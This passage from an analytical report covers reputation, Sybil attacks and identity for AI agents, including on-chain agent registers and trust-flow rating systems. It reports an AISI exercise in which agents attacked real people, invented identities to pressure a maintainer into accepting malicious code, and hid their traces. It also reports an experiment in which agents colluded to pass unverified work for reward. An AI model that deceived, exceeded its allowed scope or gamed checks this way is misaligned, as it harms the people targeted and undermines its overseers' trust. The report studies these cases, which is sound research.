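| Only the partner | 61.6% | 29.7% (39.5%) | 67.0% (3.3%) |
| The whole group | 76.0% | 57.4% (30.0%) | 72.9% (2.9%) |

When nobody had a visible number, players cooperated in 33.4% of moves. The freedom to hide therefore removed the whole benefit of having numbers when only partners kept track of one another, and about half of it when the whole group could see the records. When players hid their numbers, they cooperated in only 5% to 13% of moves, depending on the version.

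When records were public, players learned to hide less often from one game to the next, but they still hid in more than 10% of moves in the last two games. When only partners saw the record, players hid in more than 30% of moves in every game.

The small charge deterred hiding surprisingly well, given that a player who paid to hide and then defected against a cooperator still got 28 points, 3 more than for cooperating openly. Kamei had suggested beforehand that paying to hide would look especially suspicious and that partners would respond by defecting. The results give this explanation little support, because partners favoured players who showed their number about as strongly when hiding was free as when it cost something. But hardly anyone paid to hide, so there were few cases to judge from. Some players may simply dislike paying a fee.

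Kamei treats hiding as a stand-in for opening a new account, but the experiment tests anonymity more than renaming. Hiding has an advantage over whitewashing, since a player can defect anonymously and go back to an unblemished number in the next round. But the partner can see that someone is hiding, whereas a whitewasher looks like any other newcomer. Hiding a single move is more like deleting an entry from a record, as in Pei's model, except that when records were public, the group could see how often each player had hidden. Players cooperated less with those who had hidden often.

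Kamei cites an experiment by Wibral on actual changes of identity, in which people played a trust game with a fixed number of rounds. When players could change identities, both trust and trustworthiness fell significantly. Renaming and hiding therefore seem to do similar damage, but a marketplace can't infer what to charge for a new account from the success of a 2-point charge on hiding.

### AI agents with accounts to spare

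In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, ran a cybersecurity exercise 122 times with several models. It had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off some of the developers' safety filters. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents went beyond the exercise and targeted real people or organisations in 10 of the runs. Of the 19 actions it lists, 17 came from Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project on GitHub, a site where programmers share and review code. It made up several identities to press the project's maintainer, who decides which changes to accept, but the maintainer refused.

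Anthropic's own assessment described this as "a severe form of dishonesty" (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test*, 2026). In this report's terms it was a Sybil attack, because the invented people were supposed to look independent of one another. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. It only considered whitewashing, which would have meant carrying on under a new identity.

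One agent left public messages telling others working on the same challenge how to reuse its accounts, and later agents found and used them. The accounts kept their names while their users changed, so anyone who checked an account's history would have been judging one agent by another's conduct.

The attack failed because the maintainer and a member of the public examined the code. The member of the public had become suspicious and opened it in an isolated environment built for that purpose. AISI warns that in several cases the margin was narrow and the outcome depended on human vigilance.

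AISI traced the agents quickly, but it could start from its own systems, which outsiders can't do. Its security team noticed unusual traffic leaving those systems, stopped all the runs within an hour and then went through the transcripts. With GitHub's help, it removed what the agents had left behind and notified the users they had contacted. AISI's success is therefore no evidence that the maintainer, who had only the accounts to go on, could have found out who was running them.

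Unlike the invented identities, AISI had a reputation to lose. It published an account of its mistakes and tightened its controls on internet access. Reputation is supposed to work roughly this way, but it affected AISI only because AISI could recognise the agents as its own and was willing to say so.

It is less clear that a bad record could have deterred the agent itself. AISI (2026) followed up in October with *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), which recreated the exercise in simulation and found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting were simulated too. The model also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The paper also found similar results in models from other companies. In September, AISI had reported that OpenAI's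 GPT-6 Astra made such attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models.

An agent that believes the people around it are part of an exercise has no reason to care about its reputation with them. It is hard to tell whether Mythos 5 believed this, since it may have been offering an excuse. The incident was also rare and happened under unusual test conditions, so it shows what agents can do with accounts but gives little evidence of how often they do it in ordinary use.

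Having many accounts is common. Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, opened in January 2026. Soon afterwards, researchers at the security company Wiz got into its poorly protected database and found about 1.5 million registered agents but only about 17,000 human owners, an average of 88 agents per owner. Nothing stopped one person from registering agents in bulk, and people could also post while posing as agents. A reader who saw fifty agents agree on Moltbook therefore couldn't tell whether they belonged to fifty people or one, though these numbers don't show that owners used their agents to deceive anyone.

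### Vouching for newcomers

Open-source software projects have traditionally accepted contributions from strangers and judged them on their merits. In early 2026, Mitchell Hashimoto, who created the terminal program Ghostty, argued that this had worked because understanding a project and writing a plausible change took enough effort to keep most careless contributors away. He said AI tools had largely removed that effort. His tool Vouch lets a project turn away anyone no trusted member has vouched for. Members can also block an account by denouncing it, and projects can use each other's lists.

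Denouncing has the usual weakness of a blacklist. Requiring newcomers to find someone to vouch for them makes a fresh account less useful than an old one, much as Friedman and Resnick's dues do. Unlike those dues, a newcomer's wait doesn't benefit veterans, and checking the newcomer takes up a member's time.

The burden is also uneven, because a newcomer has to get a member's attention. That is easy for someone who already knows people there but hard for a beginner, who may be the kind of person the project wants to attract.

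Vouching may nevertheless suit AI agents better than dues in the form of work. An agent can easily produce dozens of small, correct changes, so a record of useful contributions no longer proves that its holder has much to lose. A trusted member's attention is still scarce, but an attacker who wants to slip malicious code into a widely used program might well think it worth winning. An attacker using invented accounts like those in the July test would first have to persuade a member to vouch for them, and every member allowed to vouch would then face the pressure that one maintainer withstood.

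## What changes when an agent can be copied as well as renamed?

An agent that can be renamed can escape a bad record. If it can also be copied, its operator can exploit a good record through many copies at once. The operator can also have copies pose as customers to create a good record for an agent that never earned one.

### Many copies, one record

Suppose that cheating a customer once brings a gain of *g*, and that losing a good record costs *R* in future business. An operator who cares about that business has no reason to let an agent cheat as long as *g* is less than *R*. Now the operator starts *n* copies that all trade under the same name. If each copy cheats one customer before word of the first betrayal spreads, the operator gains *n* × *g* but still loses only one record. The threat of losing it deters the operator only if

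*n* × *g* < *R*.

The table uses made-up values, with a gain of 10 per cheated customer and a record worth 50.

| Copies that cheat | Total gain | Loss if all share one record | Loss if each has earned its own |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 50 | 50 |
| 4 | 40 | 50 | 200 |
| 5 | 50 | 50 | 250 |
| 100 | 1,000 | 50 | 5,000 |

With a shared record, four copies would still lose by cheating, five would break even and a hundred would come out 950 ahead.

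Copies that start with blank records give the operator nothing that renaming didn't already offer. Under Friedman and Resnick's rule, each copy must accept the worse treatment given to newcomers until it builds its own record. If a copy with a record worth 50 then cheats for a gain of 10, it loses that record, so the operator's losses grow in proportion to the gains as more copies cheat. Whether a copy should inherit its original's record is a separate question, but letting copies inherit it freely clearly weakens deterrence.

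The calculation treats *R* as fixed, but it can grow with the number of copies. An operator who permanently runs a hundred copies under one name earns far more from that name than an operator with a single agent, and has correspondingly more to lose. The danger comes from a sudden increase in copies. Someone who normally runs two copies has a name worth only two copies' business, but could rent enough computing power to run a hundred for an afternoon. Customers who look up the name can see its record but not how many copies are using it.

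Dishonest human traders can also take many orders and disappear with the money, but they need time to deal with each customer. In both cases, the danger depends on how many betrayals are possible before others hear of them. Faster reporting therefore helps, and so does a limit on the number of deals open under one name at a time. With the values in the table, a limit of four would be enough. An operator's obvious way around such a limit is to produce more good records by having copies pose as satisfied customers.

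### Why strangers can't prove that they are separate parties

Reviews are informative only if the reviewers are independent of the agent they rate and of one another. *The Sybil Attack* (Douceur, 2002) found that computers on a large network cannot establish this without a trusted authority to certify that each name belongs to a different party. Neither their own tests nor what others tell them is enough.

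A test of whether two names belong to different parties has to demand something that one party couldn't do for both names at once, such as solving two computing puzzles within a time limit. But the weakest honest participant must be able to solve the puzzle, so an attacker with *k* times that participant's computing power can pass as *k* participants. If an ordinary laptop must be able to pass, a company with the power of 10,000 laptops can hold 10,000 names. All the tests also have to happen at the same time, or the attacker can solve the puzzles one after another and collect as many names as it likes.

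Vouching fails in a similar way. Suppose a network accepts any name that *q* accepted names vouch for. An attacker who controls *q* accepted names can use them to vouch for an unlimited number of others. Even an attacker no stronger than the weakest participant can get several names if honest participants test newcomers at different times. If there are 1,000 honest participants and a name needs ten of them to vouch for it, the attacker can get 100 names by presenting a different one to each group of ten in turn. Software projects that use Hashimoto's tool Vouch would be open to the first attack if they let newcomers vouch for others.

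Douceur concludes that names stay distinct only if all participants have nearly the same resources, everyone tests all the names at the same time, and each name needs more participants to vouch for it than there are dishonest or faulty ones. No large network is likely to meet these conditions. AI agents look like an especially bad case, because their operators range from hobbyists with one computer to companies with data centres. A trusted authority would solve the problem, but open markets for agents exist so that nobody has to ask an authority for permission.

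### Ratings that fake reviewers can't raise

If nobody can tell which reviewers are fake, a market could look for a rating that fakes don't affect. Cheng and Friedman proved in *Sybilproof reputation mechanisms* (2005) that no symmetric rating achieves this. Traupman explains that a rating is symmetric if relabelling the accounts leaves it unchanged. A simple average of stars is symmetric because it doesn't depend on who gave them.

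An operator can attack a symmetric rating by using the public record to create a fake twin for every account in the market and having the twins rate one another exactly as the originals did. The market then consists of two identical halves, so the rating must rank the best account's twin, which the operator owns, equal to the best account itself. A rating that gave every account the same score would withstand the attack, but it would be useless.

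Asymmetric ratings follow paths or flows of trust from a particular account, usually the buyer's own, to measure how much reaches the seller. Cheng and Friedman identified conditions under which fake accounts cannot manipulate these ratings.

One such rating is the maximum flow. Each relationship works like a pipe whose capacity is the amount of trust one agent has placed in another, and the rating is the largest amount that could flow from the buyer to the seller. *AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026) illustrates this with two honest agents, A and C, and an attacker, B, who runs several fake accounts. Only two pipes lead from the honest agents to B's accounts, each with a capacity of 10. Suppose one starts at A and the other at C, A trusts C up to 10, and A is considering buying from one of B's accounts. At most 10 can flow there directly from A and another 10 through C, so the rating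 can't exceed 20.

B can connect the fake accounts to one another with pipes of capacity 1,000, or add ten thousand more accounts. The rating stays at 20 because all flow from the honest side still has to pass through the same two pipes. A count of favourable reviews would go up with every new account.

B's rating depends on who is rating it, so B has no single score to advertise. If A trusted C only up to 3, only 3 could arrive by that route, and A's rating of B would be at most 13. An honest newcomer whom none of A's contacts has ever trusted gets a rating of 0, like a fake account with no connections, so flow ratings burden newcomers much as dues do. They also limit only the trust that B can forge. If B treats A and C well for a year, both may choose to trust it more, and B can then cheat on a larger scale.

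### An open register of agents

In January 2026, ERC-8004, a standard for registering AI agents, went live on the Ethereum blockchain, a shared ledger that anyone can read and nobody can quietly rewrite. Anyone can register an agent, which is identified by a token that the owner can transfer to somebody else. Any account except those of the agent's owner and authorised operators can then rate the agent with a number and a label of its choice, but an owner can get around this restriction by opening another account.

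In June, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) published *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, the first study of the register across several blockchains. They collected every registration and review up to 13 May on the three most active blockchains, along with the files in which owners describe their agents, and worked out what each transaction had cost. To look for Sybil attacks, they traced the first money in each reviewer's account back to its source and flagged reviewers who shared a source.

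| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file that names a service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Reviews | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Flagged reviewers | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Flagged reviews | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
| Rated agents with no reviews left after removal | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
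| Median cost of one review | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

Most of the 173,473 registered agents were little more than entries in a list. On Ethereum, 53% had no link to a description. Even the small shares in the table may be too high, since naming a service doesn't prove that it works. On Ethereum, 1% of the accounts held 58.5% of the agents. Such concentration isn't necessarily a sign of deception. One account on Base, apparently belonging to a platform, received 6,975 agents and passed nearly all of them on to separate owners' addresses.

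A common source of money doesn't prove common control either. Two strangers who withdrew their first coins from the same exchange could look connected, and Xiong and colleagues describe the groups they found only as possible coordinated campaigns. But the behaviour of the larger groups is hard to explain innocently. On Base, one operator funded 80 accounts that each gave ten agents a score of 100, and 79 of the accounts never made another transaction. On BNB Smart Chain, 20 accounts with the same funder wrote 21,863 reviews, about three quarters of all reviews there.

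After Xiong and colleagues removed the flagged reviews, most rated agents on BNB Smart Chain and Base had no reviews left. Among agents that still had some, the flagged reviews had raised scores on Ethereum by a median of 11 points, and by about 16 points for agents that named a service, which are the ones a customer might choose. On BNB Smart Chain, the flagged reviews had lowered scores by a median of about 9 points. The group of 20 accounts gave a score of 70 in almost three quarters of its reviews, so its operator may just have wanted to make the register look busy, not to sabotage agents.

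A fake review cost between about a quarter of a cent and five and a half cents, and one was usually enough. If an agent has *n* ratings with an average of *m*, raising the average to a target *t* takes about

*n*(*t* − *m*)/(100 − *t*)

additional ratings of 100. Ten ratings that average 80 would need ten more to reach 90. But most agents had so few reviews that the median agent on each blockchain needed only one.

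The register doesn't require ratings to stay between 0 and 100. A single rating can be extremely large, positive or negative, and the built-in summary is a plain average. The most-reviewed agent had 1,552 reviews averaging 99.9, and one more rating of about −155,000 would have brought its average down to 0. Some reviewers had used the same field to report an agent's revenue in dollars, and the unfiltered average would mix those figures with the scores.

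These prices are low even compared with the very small payments in this market. Among agents on Base whose payments Xiong and colleagues could trace, the median had received $0.70, or 259 times the cost of a fake review. The twin attack on symmetric ratings would also be affordable, since at the median price an operator could reproduce all 122,798 reviews on Base for about $330, plus the cost of setting up the fake accounts.

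ERC-8004 warns of Sybil attacks and leaves users, or services that assess reviewers, to decide whose reviews to count. It doesn't present the plain average as a measure of trust. But Xiong and colleagues found that these services didn't exist yet. They didn't measure whether the false scores had cost anyone money. The register has kept growing, and Zhang and colleagues report more than 550,000 registered identities on blockchain-based agent markets by October.

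Xiong and colleagues suggest replacing the average with a median and counting all reviewers with the same funder as one. A median would keep a single extreme rating from skewing the score, but the average rated agent on Ethereum had only two reviews, so a few fake reviews would still form a majority. Grouping reviewers by funder would catch careless attackers, though others could learn to fund each account from a different source.

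Another suggestion is to accept reviews only from customers who can prove that they paid. On Base, only 0.6% of reviews claimed to have such proof, and 92.6% of those came from flagged reviewers, the same share as among reviews without any evidence. The register doesn't check the claims. Even a real payment wouldn't prove much if the reviewer and the agent had the same owner, because the money would only have moved between the owner's accounts.

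### Payments as references

*Anduin* (Ramji, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) uses payments instead of reviews. Its data cover 66 million payments made between March and August 2026 through x402, a system that lets software pay for individual web requests. The payments total $6.1 million, and the median is one cent.

Anduin, a rating system they published in November, relies on some payments being more expensive to forge than others. Moving money between two of one's own accounts costs only the transaction fee, while having a fake customer pay an honest provider costs the full price. Nobody can forge a payment from the honest buyer who is looking for a recommendation. Anduin therefore starts with the providers this buyer has already paid, then moves to their other customers, and then to the new providers those customers have paid. The amounts paid set the capacities of the pipes.

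Suppose a buyer has paid a familiar provider $4. A second customer has paid $8 to that provider and $8 to a new one, and a third has paid $1 to each. The maximum flow from the buyer to the new provider is 4, because no more than $4 can leave the buyer. Many new providers reach the same limit, so the ranking is poor, and 78% of the buyers Ramji and colleagues tested got ties. The version that performed best multiplies the buyer's capacity by the number of customers the familiar provider shares with the new one. Here there are two, so up to 8 can leave the buyer and the new provider's rating is 8.

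In both versions, an attacker's rating can't exceed what its fake customers have paid the buyer's familiar providers. The limit is the same whether one fake customer pays $100 or a hundred pay $1 each.

Ramji and colleagues tested the ratings on 813 buyers who later paid an established provider for the first time. They compared Anduin with simpler methods and calculated how much an attacker would have to spend to put its own service at the top of all 813 buyers' lists.

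| Method | Buyers whose actual choice came first | Cost of first place with all 813 buyers |
|---|---|---|
| Number of customers a provider has | 3.7% | $217,539 |
| Amount fellow customers have spent with it | 12.1% | $0.02 |
| Number of fellow customers who have used it | 23.2% | $358 |
| Anduin, best version | 22.8% | $8,259 |

Anduin predicted buyers' choices no better than counting fellow customers, a standard method of online recommendation. But manipulating it cost 23 times as much, a fifth of what the 813 buyers had spent in 90 days. Ranking providers by their number of customers looks even safer only because first place was so far ahead of the rest. An attacker could get into the top ten for $848. Ranking by fellow customers' spending failed completely, since an attacker could become a fellow customer with one tiny payment and then make a huge payment to itself.

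The protection is weaker for individual buyers. Reaching first place with the biggest buyer, who had spent $12,612, would cost only $291. The attacker's fake customers also get real services for this money, so if the attacker needs those services anyway, the attack may cost almost nothing extra.

Ramji and colleagues assume that the attacker controls none of the providers a buyer already uses. An attacker that first won the buyer's business with a cheap, honest service would escape the limit. Its fake customers could then pay that service instead of someone else's, so the attacker would keep the money.

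Payments are also an imperfect sign of satisfaction. A customer who pays once, receives nothing and never comes back still counts in the provider's favour. In 51% of buyer-provider pairs, there was only one payment. Counting the days on which a customer paid, instead of the dollars, raised the share of rankings with the correct provider in first place to 25.5%. Ramji and colleagues left this measure out of their main cost comparison because waiting has no dollar price. But copying would probably make it easy to attack, because a hundred fake customers can add a hundred customer-days in a single day.

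A buyer with no history gets no ratings from Anduin, and a new provider has no ratings until a fellow customer tries it. Both problems matter in a market where few buyers stay. Of the 136,646 buyers active in the 90 days before the test, only 3,656 paid anyone in the following 30 days. Some of the others may have returned under new addresses, which the payment data can't show.

### A limit on what copies can take

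Anduin ranks sellers but leaves each buyer to decide how much money to risk. AgentValve, which Zhang and colleagues published in October, limits the payments themselves. A program on the blockchain tracks who trusts whom and how much. It lets a payment through only if the routes from buyer to seller have enough unused capacity, and then reserves that capacity until the buyer reports on the result. A good report frees the capacity and adds the amount paid to the buyer's direct trust in the seller. A neutral report, or none before the deadline, only frees the capacity, and a bad report destroys it.

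Reserving capacity solves much of the problem of copies that share a record. Suppose honest agents have extended 50 units of trust to an operator's agents and each job costs 10. Even if the operator starts a hundred copies, AgentValve lets only five payments through before a customer reports back. The copies can therefore take at most 50 at once, instead of 1,000. Giving each copy its own name doesn't help the operator, because trust from honest agents can still reach the copies only through the same limited connections.

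A new seller with no connections can buy its first trust by paying a nonrefundable fee equal to the amount of trust it receives. Someone who pays 10 to return under a new name can then steal only 10 before losing that trust, provided the victims report the theft in time.

In tests of AgentValve with up to 10,000 fake accounts, the total honest buyers could lose at any one time stayed constant. Under spending limits based on the number or value of good reviews, that total grew in proportion to the number of fakes. Zhang and colleagues had already proved that AgentValve would keep the total constant, so the tests mainly confirm that the program works as designed.

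It was less certain that honest agents could still trade. Zhang and colleagues built a trust network of 1,055 accounts from real Ethereum transactions and tried 100 payments between them. No combination of routes had enough capacity for 44 of the payments, and only 50 went through even under the most generous limits on the length and number of routes. In a much denser artificial network, all the payments went through under the same limits. AgentValve would thus block many honest purchases in a young market, where buyers also know least about sellers.

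Checking and recording a simple payment on Ethereum costs between $0.04 and $0.21. That is at least four times the median payment of one cent in Ramji and colleagues' data, although the cost is much lower on some other blockchains. For now, AgentValve makes more sense for larger purchases.

The limit caps losses at any one moment but not over time. If a buyer doesn't notice a fraud before the deadline, the capacity becomes available again and the seller can repeat the fraud. A seller can also behave well long enough to accumulate a lot of trust, then betray many customers at once. The network's first trust comes from a set of accounts that Zhang and colleagues assume to be honest, so it still relies on a small version of Douceur's trusted authority.

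Dishonest buyers can also do damage. They can repeatedly reserve capacity and say nothing until the deadline, which keeps honest buyers from using it. They can also pay for a service and falsely report that it was bad, which destroys the trust along the whole route. Zhang and colleagues prove that each dollar an attacker pays to honest agents can destroy at most *H* − 1 dollars of trust between honest agents, where *H* is the largest number of links allowed in a route. With 16 links, the limit is $15 of trust for every dollar paid, though the attacker may get some of the money back through refunds.

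A bad report removes trust only along the route that the disputed payment used. If the agent's operator runs a second agent that has won its own customers by other routes, that second agent keeps their trust, because AgentValve cannot link both agents to the same operator.

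## What should an AI agent's reputation be attached to?

If AgentValve kept its records under operators' names, a bad report would count against all of an operator's agents, but each record would also combine agents that may behave quite differently. A record deters bad conduct if it hurts whoever can influence that conduct, and it helps predict conduct if it is attached to the cause. With AI agents, the cause is often separate from whoever can influence the conduct.

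An agent's record could be attached to the company that developed the model, the model version, the running instance with its memory, the account or cryptographic key, or the principal. The table shows what happens to the record in each case when someone updates the model, copies the agent, merges it with another by pooling their memories and accounts, or sells it.

| Record belongs to | Update | Copying | Merger | Sale |
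|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Carries over | Covers every copy | Covers the new agent if it runs on the same developer's model | Stays with the developer |
| Model version | A new version starts blank | Covers every copy | Covers the new agent if it runs on the same version | Stays with the version |
| Instance with its memory | Carries over, though a new model may act differently on old memories | Both copies share the past, then diverge | Two pasts to combine | Goes to the buyer along with the memory |
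| Account or key | Carries over | Copies can share the account or open new ones | The operator can keep the better record | Goes to the buyer |
| Principal | Carries over | Covers every copy | Covers the new agent if the principal keeps it | Stays with the seller |

Developers have a lot to lose, so attaching an agent's record to its developer gives them good reason not to release models that misbehave. It does little to deter an operator who gives a well-behaved model bad instructions. It is also a crude guide for customers, because many competing products would have the same record. *Dissociative Identity* (Hu, Rong and Van Kleek, 2026) cites a 2025 index in which most AI agents ran on three model families.

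A model version's record predicts behavior better. When AISI recreated its July exercise in simulation, Claude Mythos 5 frequently attacked again, so the original incident was a useful warning about that model. But instructions also affect behavior. Hu and colleagues cite a finding that assigning a model a character can make its output up to six times as toxic. The version itself has nothing to lose from a bad reputation, so any deterrence has to work through the developer, who can retrain or withdraw it.

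Reputation deters best when it is attached to the principal, at least while someone can identify the principal. The principal chooses the agent, keeps the profits and can't escape its record by renaming or copying anything. Customers can use that record to judge how carefully the principal selects and supervises its agents, but it is less useful for predicting what a newly installed agent will do.

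### What memory carries forward

*Sticky Collusion* (Cahyono, October 2026) reports an experiment that separates the effects of an agent's model, name and memory. Two agents called Alice and Bob repeatedly checked computer code and then accepted or rejected each other's work. The rules allowed them to accept only after seeing the other's complete log. The logs ran to at least 2,000 characters, but the agents could exchange only two rounds of 200-character messages, so they could follow the rules only by rejecting. Each verdict that correctly judged the work earned 10 points, and accepting usually earned more points than rejecting.

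Cahyono counted it as collusion when both agents accepted anyway. For each of three models, he saved the histories of 15 pairs that had colluded twice, then resumed each with one change. In some runs he wiped one agent's memory, which in effect replaced it with a new agent under the same name.

| | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Reward stops** | | | |
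| Both keep their memory: episodes with collusion | 78% | 100% | 100% |
| Both lose their memory: episodes with collusion | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| One keeps its memory: how often it accepts | 73% | 99% | 56% |
| One keeps its memory: how often the newcomer accepts | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| **Reward continues** | | | |
| One keeps its memory: pairs that collude twice more within five episodes | 50% | 100% | 87% |
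| Both lose their memory: pairs that collude twice within five episodes | 13% | 100% | 27% |

In two of the three models, pairs colluded much more often when one agent remembered colluding with an earlier partner than when both agents were fresh. In the third, DeepSeek, fresh pairs already colluded so readily that there was no room for an increase. These results depended on the reward continuing. Without it, the experienced agent often kept breaking the rule, but the newcomer never joined in.

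The newcomer and its predecessor had the same model and the same name, but they behaved in opposite ways once the reward had stopped. A record under the name "Bob" would have led others to expect an agent to accept when it always refused. A record for the model version would have been just as misleading, because the two agents in each pair differed only in their memories.

Deleting part of the memory usually did not stop the collusion. Cahyono removed the past messages, the private notes or the reasons given for verdicts, and collusion continued in eight of the nine combinations of model and missing part. An operator who claims to have reset an agent may therefore have left the cause of its conduct in place.

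Completely wiping an agent's memory creates a conflict between two uses of a reputation, predicting behavior and deterring misconduct. The wiped agent behaves like a newcomer, so its old record should no longer be used to predict what it will do. But if the wipe also cleared that record, operators could misuse their agents and wipe them afterwards. It seems sensible to reset what others expect of the agent but keep the misconduct on the principal's record.

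Memory didn't fully explain the agents' behavior either. When Cahyono let complete logs through and planted faulty work, agents with a history of collusion accepted the faulty work in only 2 of 135 cases. Their record of accepting unverified work would have made them look less reliable than they were in the new situation. The experiment used one kind of task, imposed a rule nobody could satisfy, and included only pairs that had already colluded, so it doesn't show how strongly memory shapes conduct in ordinary work.

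### Selling a good record

An account's record predicts behaviour only while the same agent and operator are using the account, and a sale can replace both. Tadelis (1999), in *What's in a Name?*, modelled a market in which businesses buy and sell their names and customers can't see the change of owner. In the model, customers pay more to a business whose name has a good record, so the name is worth money even to a new owner who did nothing to earn that record.

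Tadelis showed that there can't be an equilibrium in which only good sellers buy good names. If only good sellers bought them, customers would trust anyone who held one, and a bad seller could profit by buying one too. Good sellers would keep the record clean for longer, but they have less need to buy a name, since they can build a record of their own.

Copying makes a good account even more attractive to a dishonest buyer. In the earlier example, an honest buyer would pay at most 50 for the record, but someone who planned to cheat through a hundred copies could gain 1,000 and would outbid them.

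But being able to sell an account also deters cheating. An operator about to leave the market would normally have no reason to treat its last customers well, but if it can sell its account for 50, it has reason not to risk that sale by cheating a customer for 10. Marking every sale on the record would protect customers, but it would also lower the account's price and so weaken the departing owner's reason to behave well. On an open register such as ERC-8004, transferring an agent's token to a new owner leaves a public trace, but a seller could avoid this by handing over the key to the owner's account instead.

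### The argument that reputation cannot apply

Hu and colleagues think it is misguided to look for the right place to keep an agent's record, because reputation is "structurally inapplicable" to language-model agents. They describe reputation as a loop in which others observe what someone does, reward or punish it, record it, and use the record to decide whether to trust that person again. They say the loop works only if eight conditions hold, which they roughly do for people because each person has one body that lasts, remembers and suffers.

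Hu and colleagues argue that language-model agents differ from people in four ways. They are made of parts that an operator can replace one by one. They play characters that a new prompt can change. Their memory is separate from the model, and somebody else controls it. Anyone can copy or discard them at almost no cost. The table sets out why Hu and colleagues conclude that agents fail all eight conditions.

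| What reputation needs | Why agents fail, according to Hu and colleagues |
|---|---|
| An identity that persists | Operators can change everything behind a name |
| Past conduct that predicts future conduct | New prompts and unannounced model updates change behaviour |
| Repeated dealings with the same party | A different agent may answer next time |
| Memory of what happened | Operators can erase it, and attackers can plant false memories |
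| Conduct that others can observe | An agent may behave well only when it is being tested |
| Losses that hurt | The weights stay fixed during use, so punishment leaves no lasting trace |
| An identity that is costly to replace | A fresh instance takes seconds to start |
| Others who learn from the punishment | Each agent works within its own context |

Hu and colleagues illustrate the sixth condition with a virtual jail. If an operator writes into an agent's context that it has served a sentence for misconduct, the agent may express remorse and promise to reform, but it loses the lesson when the context is cleared. They also compare giving an agent a reputation to giving a credit score to someone with dissociative identity disorder, in which one person has several distinct personality states and gaps in memory between them. Courts have never settled who is responsible when one such state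 commits an offence, and the problem is harder for agents, which lack a single body.

A bad reputation system can be worse than none, because people trust highly rated agents with more important tasks. An agent could complete thousands of trivial jobs in a few hours, use that record to win one valuable job, and then cheat on it. Hu and colleagues also worry that scoring the agent shifts blame away from its operator, whom a regulator could punish.

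They would therefore replace punishment after the event with rules enforced in advance. Their proposal ties an agent's identity cryptographically to its exact model, prompt, tools and memory, monitors its actions as they happen, and automatically restricts or stops it if it departs from its declared behaviour. They admit that the design is unfinished. For instance, it is unclear how small a change should count as creating a new agent.

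Hu and colleagues anticipate several objections:

- Firms have no bodies, but they have reputations. The reply is that people stand behind a firm. Shareholders lose money, managers may face prosecution and employees lose their jobs.
- We could hold the operator accountable. They agree that this works today, when most agents have an identifiable operator. It works less well when agents delegate to other agents, because the person at the end of the chain may neither understand nor control what happened. It fails entirely for agents that nobody runs any more, or that earn their own upkeep.
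- Models are becoming more stable. That would make an agent's character steadier, but operators could still swap its parts, erase its memory and copy it.
- Future models may learn continuously. Punishment could then have a lasting effect, but so would everything else the agent experienced, which would make its behaviour harder to predict.
- Human identity is fluid too. But nobody can run a person in parallel, reset them to last week or secretly replace them with someone else.

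### How much of the argument survives

Hu and colleagues concede a good deal in their reply about firms. A firm can replace every employee and still have a working reputation, because someone who can influence its conduct loses when its name suffers. An agent's principal or developer can play the same part. Their remaining claim is that agents without such a person will become common. They point to agents on blockchains that already control their own wallets, but the claim that such agents will make up much of the market is a forecast, and reputation could work for the rest in the meantime.

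It is also doubtful that all eight conditions are necessary. Customers don't need an agent to suffer, remember its punishment or have an expensive identity in order to predict what it will do. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that a record might support predictions about a system with no inner life, but argue that constant changes to agents make the record less useful. How much less useful depends on how often operators change an agent and how much the changes affect its behavior, which has to be measured case by case. The most serious threat to prediction is an agent that behaves well until the stakes are high, because its good record then helps it deceive people.

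Deterrence doesn't require pain either. In Feldman and Chuang's model, strategies with low payoffs die out, though no strategy feels anything. A developer could train a model on tasks in which a bad record led to lower rewards, and the model would tend to protect its record even after its weights stopped changing. An agent also doesn't have to remember an earlier punishment. People avoid fines they have never paid because they know the rule, and an agent can read the rule in its instructions.

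Cahyono's experiment supports this only weakly. With the reward still in place, he deducted 10 points for every acceptance without a complete log. When the penalty appeared only as a lower reward, the agents still colluded in 66% (GPT-6-Luna), 100% (DeepSeek) and 98% (Gemini) of episodes. When a message named the violation, the rates were 19%, 82% and 86%. Naming the violation therefore greatly reduced collusion by GPT-6-Luna, but the other two models still colluded in most episodes.

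Contrary to the eighth condition, agents can also learn from one another. In AISI's exercise, some learned from messages that an earlier agent had left. Agents could presumably read about punishments the same way, if someone published them where agents look.

Hu and colleagues overstate two of the theorems they cite. They write that Friedman and Resnick proved that cooperation collapses when names are free, but most cooperation survives if newcomers accept worse treatment at first and players stay long enough. They also say that no Sybil-proof reputation function can exist for agents, but Cheng and Friedman's impossibility result covers only symmetric functions, not those based on flows of trust.

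Their own proposal keeps a kind of reputation, since a change to the agent's configuration would trigger a new evaluation and reset its record. This ties the record more strictly to a particular configuration, which is useful for prediction. Their argument is strongest against systems that rate an account and ignore who or what is behind it. It doesn't show that reputation fails when a principal stands to lose from misconduct and customers can see when the agent has changed.

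### Thin and thick identity

Arbel and colleagues accept that today's agents have no clear boundaries, but want the law to create those boundaries. They distinguish two kinds of identity. Thin identity ties an agent's actions to a human principal, so that the law can hold that person responsible. Thick identity identifies each agent as a distinct, lasting actor with stable goals, so that rewards and penalties can apply to the agents themselves.

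They think thin identity is necessary but not enough. If a Walmart employee murdered several people, it would be strange to be able to punish only Walmart. The company might have been unable to foresee or prevent the crime, while the employee could have chosen not to commit it. An AI agent's principal is often in Walmart's position, because the point of using an agent is to avoid supervising every decision.

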